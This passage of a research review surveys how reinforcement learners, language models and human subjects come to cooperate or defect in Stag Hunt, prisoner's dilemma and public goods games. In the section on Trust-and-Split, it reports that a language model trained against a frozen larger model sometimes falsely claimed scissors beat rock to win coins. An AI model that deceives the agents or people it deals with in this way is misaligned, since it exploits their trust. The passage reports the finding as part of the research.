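Noise lets a pair leave any outcome, and over time pairs collect at the one that is hardest to leave, whether or not it is cooperative. Consistent with this, the simulated shares at always defecting and at the grim trigger first rose and then fell, while the share at win-stay lose-shift kept growing. At r = 1.5, where the later rule of thumb from Meylahn and Schäfer favours defection, the same fluctuations should work against cooperation.

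The effect of batch size was also less simple than in the Stag Hunt, and Barfuss and Meylahn found no consistent pattern across a wide set of parameters. At moderate learning and exploration rates, learners with batches of 3,000 to 5,000 rounds quickly reached high cooperation. Learners that updated after every round needed about a million rounds, ten times as many as the batch learners in the main experiment, but they also explored and learned more slowly, so batching may not explain the difference.

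Learners can take a long time to start cooperating, so short experiments may miss it. Barfuss and Meylahn suggest that Sandholm and Crites, in an early study of Q-learners in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, used too few rounds and too little exploration to see two learners cooperate often. Barfuss and Meylahn name optimism and leniency as possible ways to reach cooperation sooner.

### Does exploration help?

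Two papers from January 2026 seem to reach opposite conclusions about how exploration affects cooperation. *Exploration stabilizes learning dynamics and promotes cooperation in stochastic games* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that a moderate amount of exploration can make cooperation the only stable outcome. *How Exploration Breaks Cooperation in Shared-Policy Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Weng and Lee, 2026) found that cooperation declined steadily as exploration increased.

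In the first paper, two separate actor–critic agents play in an environment that defection can damage. While the environment is prosperous, cooperating lowers a player's payoff by 1 and raises the partner's by 5. If either player defects, the environment degrades and neither earns anything until it recovers, which happens with probability 0.05 per round whatever the players do. The agents receive a bonus for unpredictable behaviour, weighted by η, which sets how much they explore.

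In this model a learner's preference for an action, measured as the logarithm of the odds of choosing it, changes at the rate

(value of cooperating − value of defecting) − η × current preference.

The second term makes old preferences fade, so a preference lasts only as long as the current values support it. Without this term, a learner that has defected for a long time has a huge preference for defection, which would take an equally long run of contrary experience to undo.

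The equations of Geng and colleagues are simple enough to solve for this game at their discount factor of 0.9:

| Exploration weight (η) | Long-run cooperation in the prosperous environment |
|---|---|
| **0.5** | 13% or nearly 100%, depending on the start |
| **1.5** | Nearly 100% from every start |
| **3** | 52% or nearly 100%, depending on the start |
| **5.5** | 51% from every start |

At η = 1.5, the learners cannot maintain a strong enough preference for defection to keep defecting. They cooperate by accident often enough to keep the environment prosperous for longer, which makes cooperation more valuable, so they cooperate more. At η = 5.5, the bonus for unpredictability outweighs the large benefit of cooperation, and the agents choose almost at random. The first paper therefore also finds that too much exploration destroys cooperation.

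Weng and Lee placed 900 agents on a grid, each playing a prisoner's dilemma with its four neighbours. Defection does no lasting damage to the environment. The agents share one neural network, which takes as input an agent's last action and those of its neighbours, and learns from all the agents' pooled experience. Exploration starts high and declines during training. Learning then stops, and the agents play with the same low level of randomness in every condition.

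The more the network explored during training, the less it cooperated in the test, and the drop came sooner when defection was more tempting. The gap between its values for cooperating and defecting shrank towards zero, but the values themselves stayed finite. Weng and Lee conclude that the network had settled on a policy that barely distinguished the two actions, and that training had not broken down.

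They attribute the decline to the shared network, which has to learn from neighbours who behave very differently early and late in training, but has no input indicating how far training has gone. When they added the current exploration level and the stage of training to the network's inputs, cooperation no longer declined with exploration. This is good evidence that the missing information caused much of the decline.

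The evidence against sharing itself is weaker. When Weng and Lee divided the agents into ten groups with a network each, more exploration did less harm, and cooperation recovered somewhat at high levels of exploration. But these agents cooperated much less to begin with. Weng and Lee set the threshold for collapse at 55% cooperation for the single network and only 15% for the groups. They did not give each of the 900 agents its own network, so their experiment doesn't show what exploration does to independent learners.

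The two papers differ in almost every way that could affect their results. In the first, patient agents benefit from cooperating because defection ruins the environment, and exploration helps them discover this. In the second, defecting always gives a higher payoff in the current round, and cooperation depends on what the network has learned about how neighbours respond. The first also measures agents while they are still exploring, whereas the second measures them after exploration has largely stopped.

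Exploration can also remove cooperation that was based on error, as it does at the false equilibrium of learners without memory. An experimenter who sees cooperation fall as ε or η rises should therefore check whether cooperating was the better choice.

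## Neural-network and language-model learners

Nearly all the learners described so far chose between two actions, one of them cooperative. In most environments cooperation takes hundreds of moves, so a learner has to learn how to cooperate while learning whether cooperating increases its reward. Experiments with neural networks suggest that payoffs still matter in roughly the way small payoff tables predict, but that learners can miss a good outcome because they almost never reach it by chance. Language models differ in that they have been trained on text about these games before they play them.

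### Turning a long game into a two-by-two table

*Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) shows how to derive a payoff table from a video game. Its agents were independent learners, each with its own deep Q-network, and they played two games on a grid.

In Gathering, two agents collect apples worth 1 point each, which grow back after a delay. Each agent can fire a beam, and an agent that takes two hits leaves the game for a while. Firing earns no points, but the shooter can collect all the apples while the other agent is out. In Wolfpack, two wolves chase a prey. When one of them touches it, every wolf within a certain radius gets a reward, which is larger if both wolves are within that radius.

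To build the table for Gathering, Leibo and colleagues first trained agents where apples were plentiful and a hit removed the victim only briefly. These agents seldom fired, so their policies represented "cooperate". Agents trained where apples were scarce and removal lasted long fired often, so their policies represented "defect". To fill the table's four cells, they paired the policies in every combination and averaged the rewards over many episodes. They repeated this for each setting of apple growth and removal time.

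Two payoff differences, fear and greed, determine what kind of game the table describes. Fear is what a player loses by cooperating with a defector instead of defecting too. Greed is what a player gains by defecting against a cooperator. In the running Stag Hunt example, fear is 1 − (−1) = 2 and greed is 1 − 2 = −1, so only fear discourages cooperation. In the two-player public goods game at r = 1.5, fear and greed are both 1. When greed is negative and fear is positive, the critical belief is fear / (fear − greed), which is 2/3 in the Stag Hunt.

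Most of the social dilemmas in Gathering were prisoner's dilemmas. Wolfpack produced prisoner's dilemmas, Stag Hunts and games of chicken (greed without fear), depending on the settings.

But the payoff table doesn't show how hard each policy is to learn. Larger networks defected more in Gathering and less in Wolfpack. Leibo and colleagues attribute this to the skill each policy requires. In Gathering, an agent needs good aim to defect, while picking apples peacefully hardly depends on the other agent. In Wolfpack, the wolves have to coordinate to cooperate, and hunting alone is easier. The same change in the learner can therefore increase cooperation in one game and reduce it in another, even if both games have the same kind of payoff table.

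In both grid games, agents with higher discount factors, which care more about future rewards, defected more. In the repeated games of earlier sections, by contrast, patience made cooperation possible. The result in Gathering is probably because shooting a rival takes time now and brings extra apples only later.

### Stag Hunts on a grid and in Pong

Peysakhovich and Lerer, whose theorem on prosocial rewards came up earlier, also tested the idea on neural networks that learned by policy gradient from the pixels on the screen. They built four games, three of them on a 5 × 5 grid and one from the Atari game Pong:

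| Game | Safe choice | Risky joint choice | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Markov Stag Hunt** | Pick plants for 1 point each | Step on the stag together for 5 points each | An agent alone on the stag loses g points |
| **Harvest** | Pick a young plant for 1 point | Wait until it matures, when picking it gives both agents 2 points | The partner picks it young |
| **Escalation** | Stop early | Keep stepping onto the marked square together for 1 point each | If the partner stops, a penalty that grows with the streak |
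| **Escalation Pong** | Drop the ball early | Keep the rally going for 1 point each per hit | If the partner drops the ball, a penalty that grows with the rally |

As in the small games, agents generally coordinated less when risk was higher and more when rewards were prosocial. The size of the effect varied a lot, though. Making one agent prosocial helped in Harvest but did little in the Markov Stag Hunt.

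The explanation is that untrained agents rarely reach the stag together. The stag moves towards the nearest agent, so early in training the agent it pursues tends to step onto it by accident while the partner is elsewhere. As a rough estimate, a partner wandering at random over 25 squares will be on the stag's square about 4% of the time. At g = 1, and ignoring the plants, stepping on the stag has a positive expected reward only if the partner is there more than one time in six. For an agent that weighs both agents' rewards equally, the threshold is one time in eleven, which is still more than twice the rate expected by chance. Such an agent also learns to avoid the stag. When both agents are prosocial, each has an additional reason to join a partner who would otherwise be penalized for reaching the stag alone.

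Hunting the stag pays in this game if the partner cooperates more than one time in six, compared with two thirds of the time in the running game, so on payoffs alone this should be an easy Stag Hunt. The agents fail because a random partner cooperates far less often than one time in six. In another version, the stag ran away from the agents, and they never learned to hunt it.

Harvest is easier because agents come across mature plants by accident. If one agent waits, the other soon finds a mature plant, earns 2 points and learns to wait too. Peysakhovich and Lerer note that changing how long plants stay young does not change the payoffs of either equilibrium, but it does change what a random policy earns and therefore which equilibrium the agents learn.

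In the two Escalation games, payoffs changed smoothly with risk instead of jumping between two outcomes. These games have many equilibria, one for each streak length. Suppose the penalty is half a point per step of the streak and falls only on an agent whose partner stops first. An agent that considers only the next step should continue after one step if it expects its partner to continue with probability above 1/3, and after ten steps if that probability is above 5/6. Higher risk makes a pair stop sooner but doesn't necessarily end cooperation altogether.

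Both papers suggest that a payoff table predicts where learners end up only if they visit all of its cells often enough. Exploration guarantees this in a two-action game, but in a grid world, hunting the stag together is one of a vast number of joint behaviours, and random moves may almost never produce it. The Overcooked runs described earlier, where the median score was zero under every method, look like another example, though nobody has shown that the learners failed because they rarely discovered successful joint behaviour.

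### Training language models on their own reward

Language models should have less trouble than small networks discovering cooperation. A model pretrained on text about cooperation can cooperate in the first round, before any training on the game. If small networks failed only because they never found the cooperative policy, language models trained the same way ought to succeed.

*Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues, 2025) found that language models trained as independent learners did not cooperate. The experiments used open models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families and a policy gradient method that compares each game's reward with the average reward from similar games. Each player's update used only that player's own reward. The two players shared weights because one model played both seats, but their learning was otherwise independent.

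The first of the three games, the repeated prisoner's dilemma, has the same structure as a two-player public goods game with r between 1 and 2, though none of the three was called a public goods game or a Stag Hunt. In the second, players divided hats, books and balls that they valued differently. The third, Trust-and-Split, added conversation. Each player got a private hand of rock, paper or scissors. The player with the winning hand valued each coin at 10, and the other valued it at 1. They exchanged messages and then each asked for a number of coins. If together they asked for more coins than there were, each got a share in proportion to their request.

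If both players ask for all ten coins, each gets five, worth 50 points to the player with the winning hand and 5 to the other, for an average of 27.5. If the player with the losing hand asks for nothing, the other gets 100, for an average of 50. The player with the losing hand therefore gives up 5 points so that the partner gains 50, and the roles change from round to round. If play continues indefinitely, the grim trigger should sustain this cooperation for any discount factor above about 0.18.

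Every model family still ended at greedy play in every game. In the prisoner's dilemma, the models' rewards started above the greedy level and gradually fell to it. In the other two games, the Qwen models earned more than greedy play for a while before their rewards collapsed to the greedy level, while Llama and Gemma started with low rewards and moved directly to greedy play. In Trust-and-Split, the trained models sent each other truthful messages about their hands but still asked for all the coins.

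The games had a fixed length, but Piche and colleagues saw no difference when the length was random. A fixed length could have mattered because, in theory, players who know which round is last can have a reason to defect in it, and then in the rounds before it.

These language models ended up in mutual defection even though they shared weights and started out cooperative. Those conditions are similar to the shared table and optimistic start that could lead Bertrand and colleagues' simple learners out of mutual defection.

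### Rewarding reciprocity

Piche and colleagues then tried Advantage Alignment, a method that accounts for how the partner will learn. An action's "advantage" is how much better it turned out than the policy's average. Ordinary training reinforces a player's action at time t in proportion to its own advantage, A₁(t). Advantage Alignment reinforces it in proportion to

A₁(t) + βγ × A₂(t) × (discounted sum of player 1's earlier advantages),

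where A₂(t) is the partner's advantage and β sets the strength of the correction. If player 1 has been doing well, the sum is positive and the correction favours actions that help the partner. If player 1 has been doing badly, the sign flips and the correction favours actions that hurt the partner. The rule therefore pushes a model towards rewarding good treatment and punishing bad.

In the prisoner's dilemma, Qwen 2.5 models with 7 billion parameters learned to cooperate with cooperators and with themselves, and to defect against defectors after losing the first round. The results for Trust-and-Split include a third kind of model, which trained on the sum of both players' rewards. This is the prosocial reward with equal weights, up to scale. The numbers are average rewards per round:

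| Policy | With its own kind | Against a greedy model | What the greedy model gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Greedy (own reward)** | 27.5 | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| **Prosocial (summed rewards)** | 49.9 | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| **Advantage Alignment** | 41.6 | 26.2 | 30.0 |

Prosocial models do almost perfectly with each other but very badly with a greedy partner. Peysakhovich and Lerer had warned of this problem in games other than the Stag Hunt.

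The method of Leibo and colleagues can also be applied to the language models in the table, but the resulting game depends on which policy counts as cooperation. If the prosocial policy does, greed is 50.6 − 49.9 = 0.7 and fear is 27.5 − 17.5 = 10, so Trust-and-Split is a prisoner's dilemma with almost no greed. If Advantage Alignment does, greed is 30.0 − 41.6 = −11.6 and fear is 1.3, which makes it a Stag Hunt with a critical belief of about 0.10. (The fear is small enough to be noise, in which case cooperation would be even safer.) The underlying game is the same in both cases. A reduced table depends on the choice of policies as well as the game, and a report that an environment "is" a prisoner's dilemma usually assumes such a choice.

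At a critical belief of 0.10, plain gradient learners choosing between these two complete policies would cooperate from about 98% of starting points. The models trained on their own reward never did. They had to build up cooperation that responds to the partner's behaviour through small changes, most of which don't increase reward by themselves, rather than choose between complete policies. This is another form of the discovery problem, because the models could already cooperate but training on their own reward didn't lead them to make cooperation conditional.

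Piche and colleagues also froze one player and trained another against it. Against a frozen GPT-OSS-120B, a larger open model from OpenAI, the learner's reward rose steadily at the larger model's expense. The learner sometimes claimed that scissors beat rock, and the larger model went along with it. Against a frozen Advantage Alignment model, the learner ended up cooperating because no other strategy earned it more reward.

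The method requires each player to have the other's advantages during training, so the learners are no longer independent, although the finished model plays without that information. It also isn't reliable yet. Two of eight runs still turned greedy, which lowers the averages. If those two runs earned 27.5 in Trust-and-Split, the other six must have averaged about 46 to produce the 41.6 in the table. Performance also depended on the rest of the training setup. Without games against older copies of itself, the model turned greedy when dividing hats, books and balls. When the researchers applied the setup to another model, Olmo 3, without retuning, all three runs broke down into malformed output.

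### Models that only read the rules

Most studies of language models in these games do not train the model. They describe the game in a prompt and record its choices. Because the model's weights stay fixed, it can adapt during play only through the history in the prompt.

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six language models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, on four social dilemmas. One was a three-player public goods game with a multiplier of 1.5. The prompts told each model to maximise its own points. In single-shot games, the newer models defected nearly always, with or without step-by-step reasoning. Only the older GPT-4o cooperated about half the time, but it kept its coin in roughly 80% of cases in the public goods game.

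Tewolde and colleagues then changed the rules in several ways. They proved that each of the following can support full cooperation in equilibrium, given enough patience where the game repeats:

- **Repetition.** The same players meet again with probability 0.8 after each round and see the last three rounds.
- **Reputation.** Partners change every round, but players see their new partner's record. In an extended version they also see the records of the partner's earlier partners.
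- **Mediation.** Players can hand their choice to a mediator with a published rule, such as "contribute if all three players delegate, otherwise keep".
- **Contracts.** Players can agree on payments that depend on actions. In the public goods game, contributing costs half a point, so a contract that pays each contributor 1 point, collected from the other two, makes contributing the better choice whatever they do. If everybody contributes, the payments cancel out.

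The models proposed and voted on the terms of mediation and contracts. The first three columns below show how much of the possible gain from cooperation the models achieved, where 0% is the payoff if all defect and 100% is the payoff if all cooperate. The last column shows the average payoff in a Stag Hunt, out of a possible 5.

| | All four dilemmas | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Stag Hunt |
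|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No change** | 7% | 10% | 3% | 3.67 |
| **Repetition** | 59% | 77% | 33% | 4.79 |
| **Reputation** | 32% | 41% | 17% | 4.96 |
| **Reputation, extended** | 23% | 36% | 10% | 4.89 |
| **Mediation** | 70% | 83% | 47% | 4.71 |
| **Contracts** | 80% | 84% | 88% | 4.33 |

The public goods game was harder than the prisoner's dilemma under every rule except contracts. Group size probably explains the gap under repetition, because a player in a group of three can't punish one free rider without also hurting the third player, and several models started the repeated game by free-riding. Patience can't explain the gap, since both games need a continuation probability of at least 0.5 by the grim trigger calculation.

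More information about reputations made outcomes slightly worse. Tewolde and colleagues report that changing the continuation probability to 0.7 or 0.9 made little difference in the prisoner's dilemma. But the original value and both alternatives are above the threshold of 0.5, so this is weak evidence about whether the models respond to the threshold. A value below it, such as 0.3, would have been a better test.

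The averages cover every combination of models, including weak ones. Tewolde and colleagues also simulated a population in which users gradually switch to whichever model earns more. With no change to the rules, the public goods population ended with an average payoff of 1.00, meaning that nobody contributed, while the Stag Hunt population ended at 5.00, with everyone hunting stag. The proofs predict this contrast, although the Stag Hunt population began with many stag hunters. With repetition, mediation or contracts, the public goods population reached at least 99% of the possible gain. Only the models' shares of the population changed during the simulation, so these results don't show the models learning.

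### Newer models over many rounds

A model that defects in a single round may still cooperate when the game is repeated. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) tested 25 models on 38 games. Cooperation ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6, while scores in coordination games, a family that includes the Stag Hunt, stayed between 0.62 and 0.85. It makes sense that models differ less in coordination games, since players gain nothing there by exploiting a cooperative partner.

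Cooperation rates also differed between versions of the same company's models. The rate fell from 50.3% to 1.5% over successive releases of OpenAI's small models and rose from 8.3% to 56.8% in Google's Flash line. A cooperation rate for language models is therefore hard to interpret without the model version, just as a rate for reinforcement learners is hard to interpret without the discount factor.

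In ten-round games, Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 87% of the time in the first round, more than 54% of the time in every round through the ninth, and never in the tenth. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time in the last round, when a partner could no longer retaliate. Affonso suggests that cooperation may be a goal in itself for such models, but can't rule out that they don't reason backwards from the last round.

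Prompted models rarely lower their contributions over the course of a public goods game. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026), seven of eleven models contributed more at the end of a repeated game than at the start, three contributed the same, and one contributed less. A simple reinforcement learner in the same environment lowered its contribution by only 3% of its endowment. Steady contributions over a few rounds are therefore weak evidence that something other than reward is guiding a player, because the player may just be learning slowly, as the softmax learners in earlier sections did.

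Free-riding takes a different form in games with a target. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* placed newer models in mixed groups of six that had to raise a minimum sum. Most models gave less as the number of Grok 4.20 players, which contributed generously, rose from one to five. In groups with five Grok players, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5 stopped contributing once the group had reached its target, while GPT-5.6 Luna gave less from the start. Both responses are sensible for a self-interested player in a threshold game. Qwen3-235B didn't cut back in this way but often gave nothing in the last round. Of the failed mixed groups that included it, 92% would have reached the target if every Qwen player that gave nothing in the last round had given 2 instead, with everything else unchanged.

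### Players who have read the textbook

When a prompted language model defects in the last round, the defection comes from its training, which included a great deal of game theory. The model can't have learned it from playing the game, because it has never played that last round before and its weights don't change. Prompting studies therefore measure the habits and knowledge a model already has, and can't show how repeated reward would change its behaviour. They also give the model information that an independent learner lacks, such as the payoffs and the partner's past moves.

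Some studies tell the players which game they are playing. *Byzantine Cheap Talk* (2026) tells its four players that they are in a "Stag Hunt Game" where everyone gets 10 points if all hunt stag, a hare is worth 3, and a failed stag hunt earns 0. A model can then recall the textbook advice for the stag hunt without considering the payoffs.

Researchers usually respond by disguising the game. Piche and colleagues called the actions A and B, Tewolde and colleagues used A0 and A1, and Affonso used randomised labels. Models often identify the game anyway. In one response that Tewolde and colleagues print, the model calls the disguised game "a classic Prisoner's Dilemma". Affonso's models, offered options J and F, wrote about cooperating, defecting and dominant strategies. In *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction* (2026), a model identified a public goods game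 from a description of a shared pot and a multiplier of 1.3.

Changing a game's payoffs is a better test of whether models use them than relabelling the game. In *CoopEval*, models proposed contracts that created payoffs no textbook lists. Most models switched to contributing when a contract made that the better choice, so they must have been using the payoffs at least in part. GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B sometimes failed under contracts even in the Stag Hunt, where agreement should have been easy, so weaker models may rely more on familiar patterns.

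This objection applies less to trained models. Recognising a game may explain how a model plays at the start of training, but it doesn't explain why the model then becomes greedier, especially in Trust-and-Split, which Piche and colleagues invented for the purpose. A simple check for prompted models, borrowed from the multiplier sweeps, is to give three players a multiplier of 4 instead of 1.5. Every player then gains by contributing, so a model that keeps its coins is repeating the standard answer to a different game.

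## How the learners compare with people

Economists have long paid people to play these games. Their experiments can help test the learning models, because people who play a game repeatedly may also learn by trial and error. In coordination games, people mostly move in the direction that the critical belief predicts, often within ten rounds. In public goods games, contributions usually fall over time, as a slow learner's would, but researchers disagree about whether learning is the reason.

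### The weakest link

Peysakhovich and Lerer's learners coordinated poorly in the weak-link game, where the lowest effort in the group determines everyone's payoff. The classic experiment with people is by van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990), in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*. Groups of 14 to 16 students chose efforts from 1 to 7, and each student earned, in dollars,

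0.60 + 0.20 × (lowest effort in the group) − 0.10 × (own effort).

If everyone chose 7, each earned $1.30 per round, and if everyone chose 1, each earned $0.70. A student who chose 7 while someone else chose 1 earned $0.10. After each round, the students normally learned only the lowest effort. Crawford (1991), in *An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results*, summarises what happened:

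| Players | Cost per unit of effort | Result |
|---|---|---|
| **Large group** | $0.10 | 72% at the lowest effort within 10 rounds |
| **Same group, free effort** | None | 96% at the highest effort by round 5 |
| **Same group, cost restored** | $0.10 | 84% at the lowest effort within 5 rounds |
| **Pairs, same partner** | $0.10 | 90% at the highest effort within 7 rounds |
| **Pairs, new partner each round** | $0.10 | No clear trend |

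Raising effort from 6 to 7 gains a player 10 cents if all the others choose 7 and loses 10 cents otherwise, so it pays only if the chance that they all do is above one half. In a group of 15, each of the other 14 would have to choose 7 with a probability above 95%. Groups reached 96% when effort was free, but even that rate gives only about a 56% chance that all 14 choose 7. It is therefore not surprising that cooperation collapsed when the cost returned.

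The pairs' behavior is harder to explain with independent learning. The threshold is one half whether or not partners stay the same, but only pairs with fixed partners rose to the highest choice. Crawford suggests that people tried to influence their partner's later choices only when they kept the same partner. An independent learner ignores this influence, while the peer-learning correction in Meta-MAPG accounts for it.

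The speed of the collapse also shows that the students were not learning only from their own rewards. In ten rounds, a Q-learner with seven actions would try each one only once or twice. The students could use the payoff table and the announced minimum to calculate what each lower effort level would have earned them.

In *Learning Dynamics, Lock-in, and Equilibrium Selection in Experimental Coordination Games*, Crawford (1997) fitted a learning model to these experiments. He estimated that players began very unsure of what others would do and that this uncertainty declined to zero with experience, but by then it had already affected which equilibrium they reached. An exploration rate that declines during training has a similar effect, since early random choices can determine an outcome that persists after exploration stops.

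Starting points mattered more in a related experiment, published in 1991, in which payoffs depended on the median effort of nine people. One low choice could no longer drag the group down, and nearly all groups settled at their first-round median.

In their survey *When and Why?*, Devetag and Ortmann report that other experimenters have reproduced the weak-link collapse with groups as small as six. They still conclude that coordination failure is probably the exception, because modest design changes often prevent or reduce it. Longer games, lower effort costs and a larger reward for the best equilibrium all helped. In a Stag Hunt where most people chose hare, letting both players send messages before choosing eliminated the failures.

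### Stag Hunts with changing partners

In *Optimization Incentives and Coordination Failure in Laboratory Stag Hunt Games*, Battalio, Samuelson and van Huyck (2001) compared three games with the same critical belief but different losses from choosing wrongly. They divided 192 people into groups of eight, and each person played 75 rounds with partners drawn at random from their group. The shares in the table come from *The Determinants of Efficient Behavior in Coordination Games* (Dal Bó, Fréchette and Kim, 2020), which pooled data from eight experiments. The shares for the low-stakes game also include 64 people from a later experiment with equivalent payoffs.

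| | High stakes | Medium stakes | Low stakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Both hunt stag** | 45 | 45 | 45 |
| **Stag alone** | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Hare beside a stag hunter** | 35 | 40 | 42 |
| **Both hunt hare** | 40 | 20 | 12 |
| **Critical belief (p\*)** | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| **Chose stag in round 1** | 53% | 70% | 75% |
| **Chose stag in round 8** | 31% | 55% | 71% |

All three groups started below the critical belief and moved towards hare, as gradient learners would. If a share q of the group hunts stag, stag earns 50q − 40 more than hare in the high-stakes game, 25q − 20 more in the medium-stakes game and 15q − 12 more in the low-stakes game. At the first-round shares, stag therefore earned 13.5, 2.5 and 0.75 less than hare, respectively. A gradient learner moves faster when this difference is larger, and people also moved towards hare fastest in the high-stakes game and slowest in the low-stakes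 game.

The stakes may not be the cause, however. Hare pays between 35 and 40 in the high-stakes game but between 12 and 42 in the low-stakes game, so lowering the stakes also made hare riskier. *Optimization incentive and relative riskiness in experimental coordination games* varies each factor while holding the other constant, and finds that changing relative riskiness had a large effect on how often people chose each action, while raising the stakes had none.

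The pooled data from 970 people allow a broader test of the critical belief. If people respond to how others have been playing, the share choosing stag should rise when it starts above p\* and fall when it starts below. Between rounds 1 and 8, the share moved in the predicted direction for 12 of the 14 combinations of payoffs. Of the remaining two, it stayed at 90% in one and fell from 73% to 53% in the other, although it had started above that game's p\* of 0.69.

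This is good evidence for the critical belief, but not for reinforcement learning in particular, because a player who chose the best reply to the previous round would move the same way.

The critical belief also predicts the direction of change much better than it predicts the final share. When p\* was between 0.5 and 0.9, the share choosing stag in round 8 ranged from 0% to 90% across games. Even in the medium-stakes game above, the share ranged from 13% to 88% across groups with identical payoffs. Dal Bó and colleagues found that some of the variation at p\* = 0.8 came from how often the same two people could expect to meet, and that people chose stag more where they met more often.

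They also found no consistent difference when experimenters paid people by a lottery designed to cancel out their attitudes to risk, so ordinary risk aversion probably does not explain why people choose hare. The lottery would not remove the kind of bias that ε-greedy learners get from sampling stag too rarely after bad luck.

### When people don't know the payoffs

Players in those experiments could read the payoffs before their first choice. *Inefficient Learning Leads to Efficient Coordination* reports a laboratory experiment in which players had to discover the payoffs, as the paper's simulated learners did. Each of 45 pairs controlled two mice on a screen and moved them left or right, towards a stag or a hare 20 steps away. Each step used energy. Hunting the stag together yielded four times as much as hunting a hare, and hunting the stag alone yielded nothing.

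The pairs played 5,186 rounds, about 115 each. Both players went for stag in 56% of rounds, both went for hare in 27%, and they went for different animals in 17%. The paper presents these results as agreeing with its model, in which pairs always ended up coordinating and about half of the fastest learners reached stag.

The fit is loose because the experiment's 56% is a share of rounds, while the model's 50% is a share of pairs that ended at stag. The experimental figure could mean that about half the pairs always hunted stag or that every pair did so about half the time. The model's figure also ranges from about 50% to 90% at these payoffs, depending on the learning rate, so the model could have matched many other results.

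People coordinated more than chance would produce. They chose stag 65% of the time overall, so two players choosing independently would have made different choices in 46% of rounds. The actual figure was 17%. Unlike the simulated learners, however, people could see each other move, so a player could follow their partner. The paper names this as the main limitation of its model.

It also reports that pairs converged in an average of only 334 milliseconds. However, it counts a split as convergence, so a short time doesn't show that the players had agreed on anything.

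The pooled experiments are a more informative comparison. The critical belief here is 0.25, which makes stag an easy choice for someone who knows the payoffs. In the two pooled games with a critical belief of 1/3, 96% and 100% of people chose stag by round 8, although they kept changing partners. The mouse experiment differed in several ways, but its lower rate suggests that people, like neural networks on a grid, can miss a good outcome when they have to discover it.

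### Why contributions decline

In a typical public goods experiment, four people play for ten rounds, contributing about half of their coins on average at first and less as the game goes on. People contribute more when they get back more of each coin they put in. Isaac and Walker (1988), in *Group Size Effects in Public Goods Provision*, found much higher contributions when the contributor got back 0.75 of each coin than when the return was 0.30. In a group of four, those returns correspond to r = 3 and r = 1.2.

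A self-interested player with accurate estimates would contribute nothing at a return of either 0.75 or 0.30. A higher return could raise contributions through generosity, because each contribution helps others more, or through mistakes, because each mistake costs less. With accurate estimates and a temperature of 0.5, a learner like Mintz and Fu's would contribute a single coin 38% of the time at a return of 0.75 and 20% of the time at 0.30.

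Cooperation declines for similar reasons in learners and people. Burton-Chellew, Nax and West (2015), in *Payoff-based learning explains the decline in cooperation in public goods games*, argue that people start out mistaken about which choices earn the most and learn to earn more. They compared several learning rules on players who had different amounts of information. Some players knew only that they could put coins into a "black box" that paid coins back, so they were about as close to independent learners as people can be. A rule in which players try to improve their own income explained behaviour best, and players stopped matching others' contributions when the consequences of contributing were clearer.

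The rival explanation is that most people are conditional cooperators, who contribute if others do. Experimenters usually identify them by asking people how much they would give at each possible average contribution by the others. *Identifying Latent Intentions via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hausladen, Engel and Schubert, 2026) cites a meta-analysis that classified 61.3% of people as conditional cooperators and 19.2% as free riders. Contributions among conditional cooperators can fall even if nobody learns anything about the payoffs. If everyone gives 90% of the previous round's average, a group that starts by giving 50% of its endowment will give only 19% by round ten.

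Critics reply that confused players may also follow the others' contributions in such a questionnaire, without wishing to reciprocate. Hausladen and colleagues describe the dispute as unresolved. Many researchers think both confusion and social motives play a part. However, a 2016 paper attributed cooperation to confusion alone, and a 2024 paper rejected that conclusion.

### Inferring what players want

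Hausladen and colleagues try to infer what people value from their actions instead of deciding it in advance. Their method runs Q-learning in reverse, looking for rewards that would lead a Q-learner to act as people did. It allows each player two sets of rewards, which they call a cooperative and a defecting intention, and estimates how likely the player is to switch between them each round. The data cover 50,390 decisions by 2,938 people.

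Before applying this method, they grouped players by the shape of their contributions over time, so that two people who stopped contributing in different rounds could still be in the same group. In ten-round games, one group started near full contribution and then abruptly stopped for good, some early and some late. This pattern resembles the grim trigger, which hardly ever appeared among the Q-learners simulated by Meylahn and Schäfer. These players could also have stopped because they suddenly realised that keeping their endowment earns more.

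Whatever their motive, such players can make average curves misleading. If ten people each drop from full contribution to nothing in a different round, the group average falls by ten percentage points per round. A learner that reduces its contribution gradually could match that average exactly, even though none of the ten people behaved that way.

The main new finding is a type called "Switchers", who make up 21.4% of the players and change intention in nearly half of all rounds. Hausladen and colleagues interpret these changes as active experimentation and recommend patience with partners who defect, because Switchers often return to cooperation.

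That interpretation is uncertain because the evidence fits the confusion explanation at least as well. Someone choosing at random would, like the Switchers, switch about half the time and show almost no link between one round and the next. Switchers also responded only weakly to what their group did, with a correlation of 0.14 compared with 0.41 for other players.

Switchers were less common in longer games, making up 41% of players in games of 7 rounds, 34% at 10 rounds, 10% at 20 and none at 30. Learning could explain this decline, but the games of different lengths came from different experiments. The groups also overlap, since 26.9% of players in the 10-round games were closer to another group than to their own. Because the method assumes that people act like Q-learners with unknown rewards, it can't test whether they do.

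### Cleaning a river together

In *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game*, Hughes, Zhu and colleagues (2025) directly compared people with trained neural networks. In their video game, Clean Up, five players earn points by collecting apples in an orchard. The apples grow only if a nearby river is clean enough, and players can't collect apples while cleaning it. Everyone benefits from a clean river, so each player is tempted to leave the cleaning to others.

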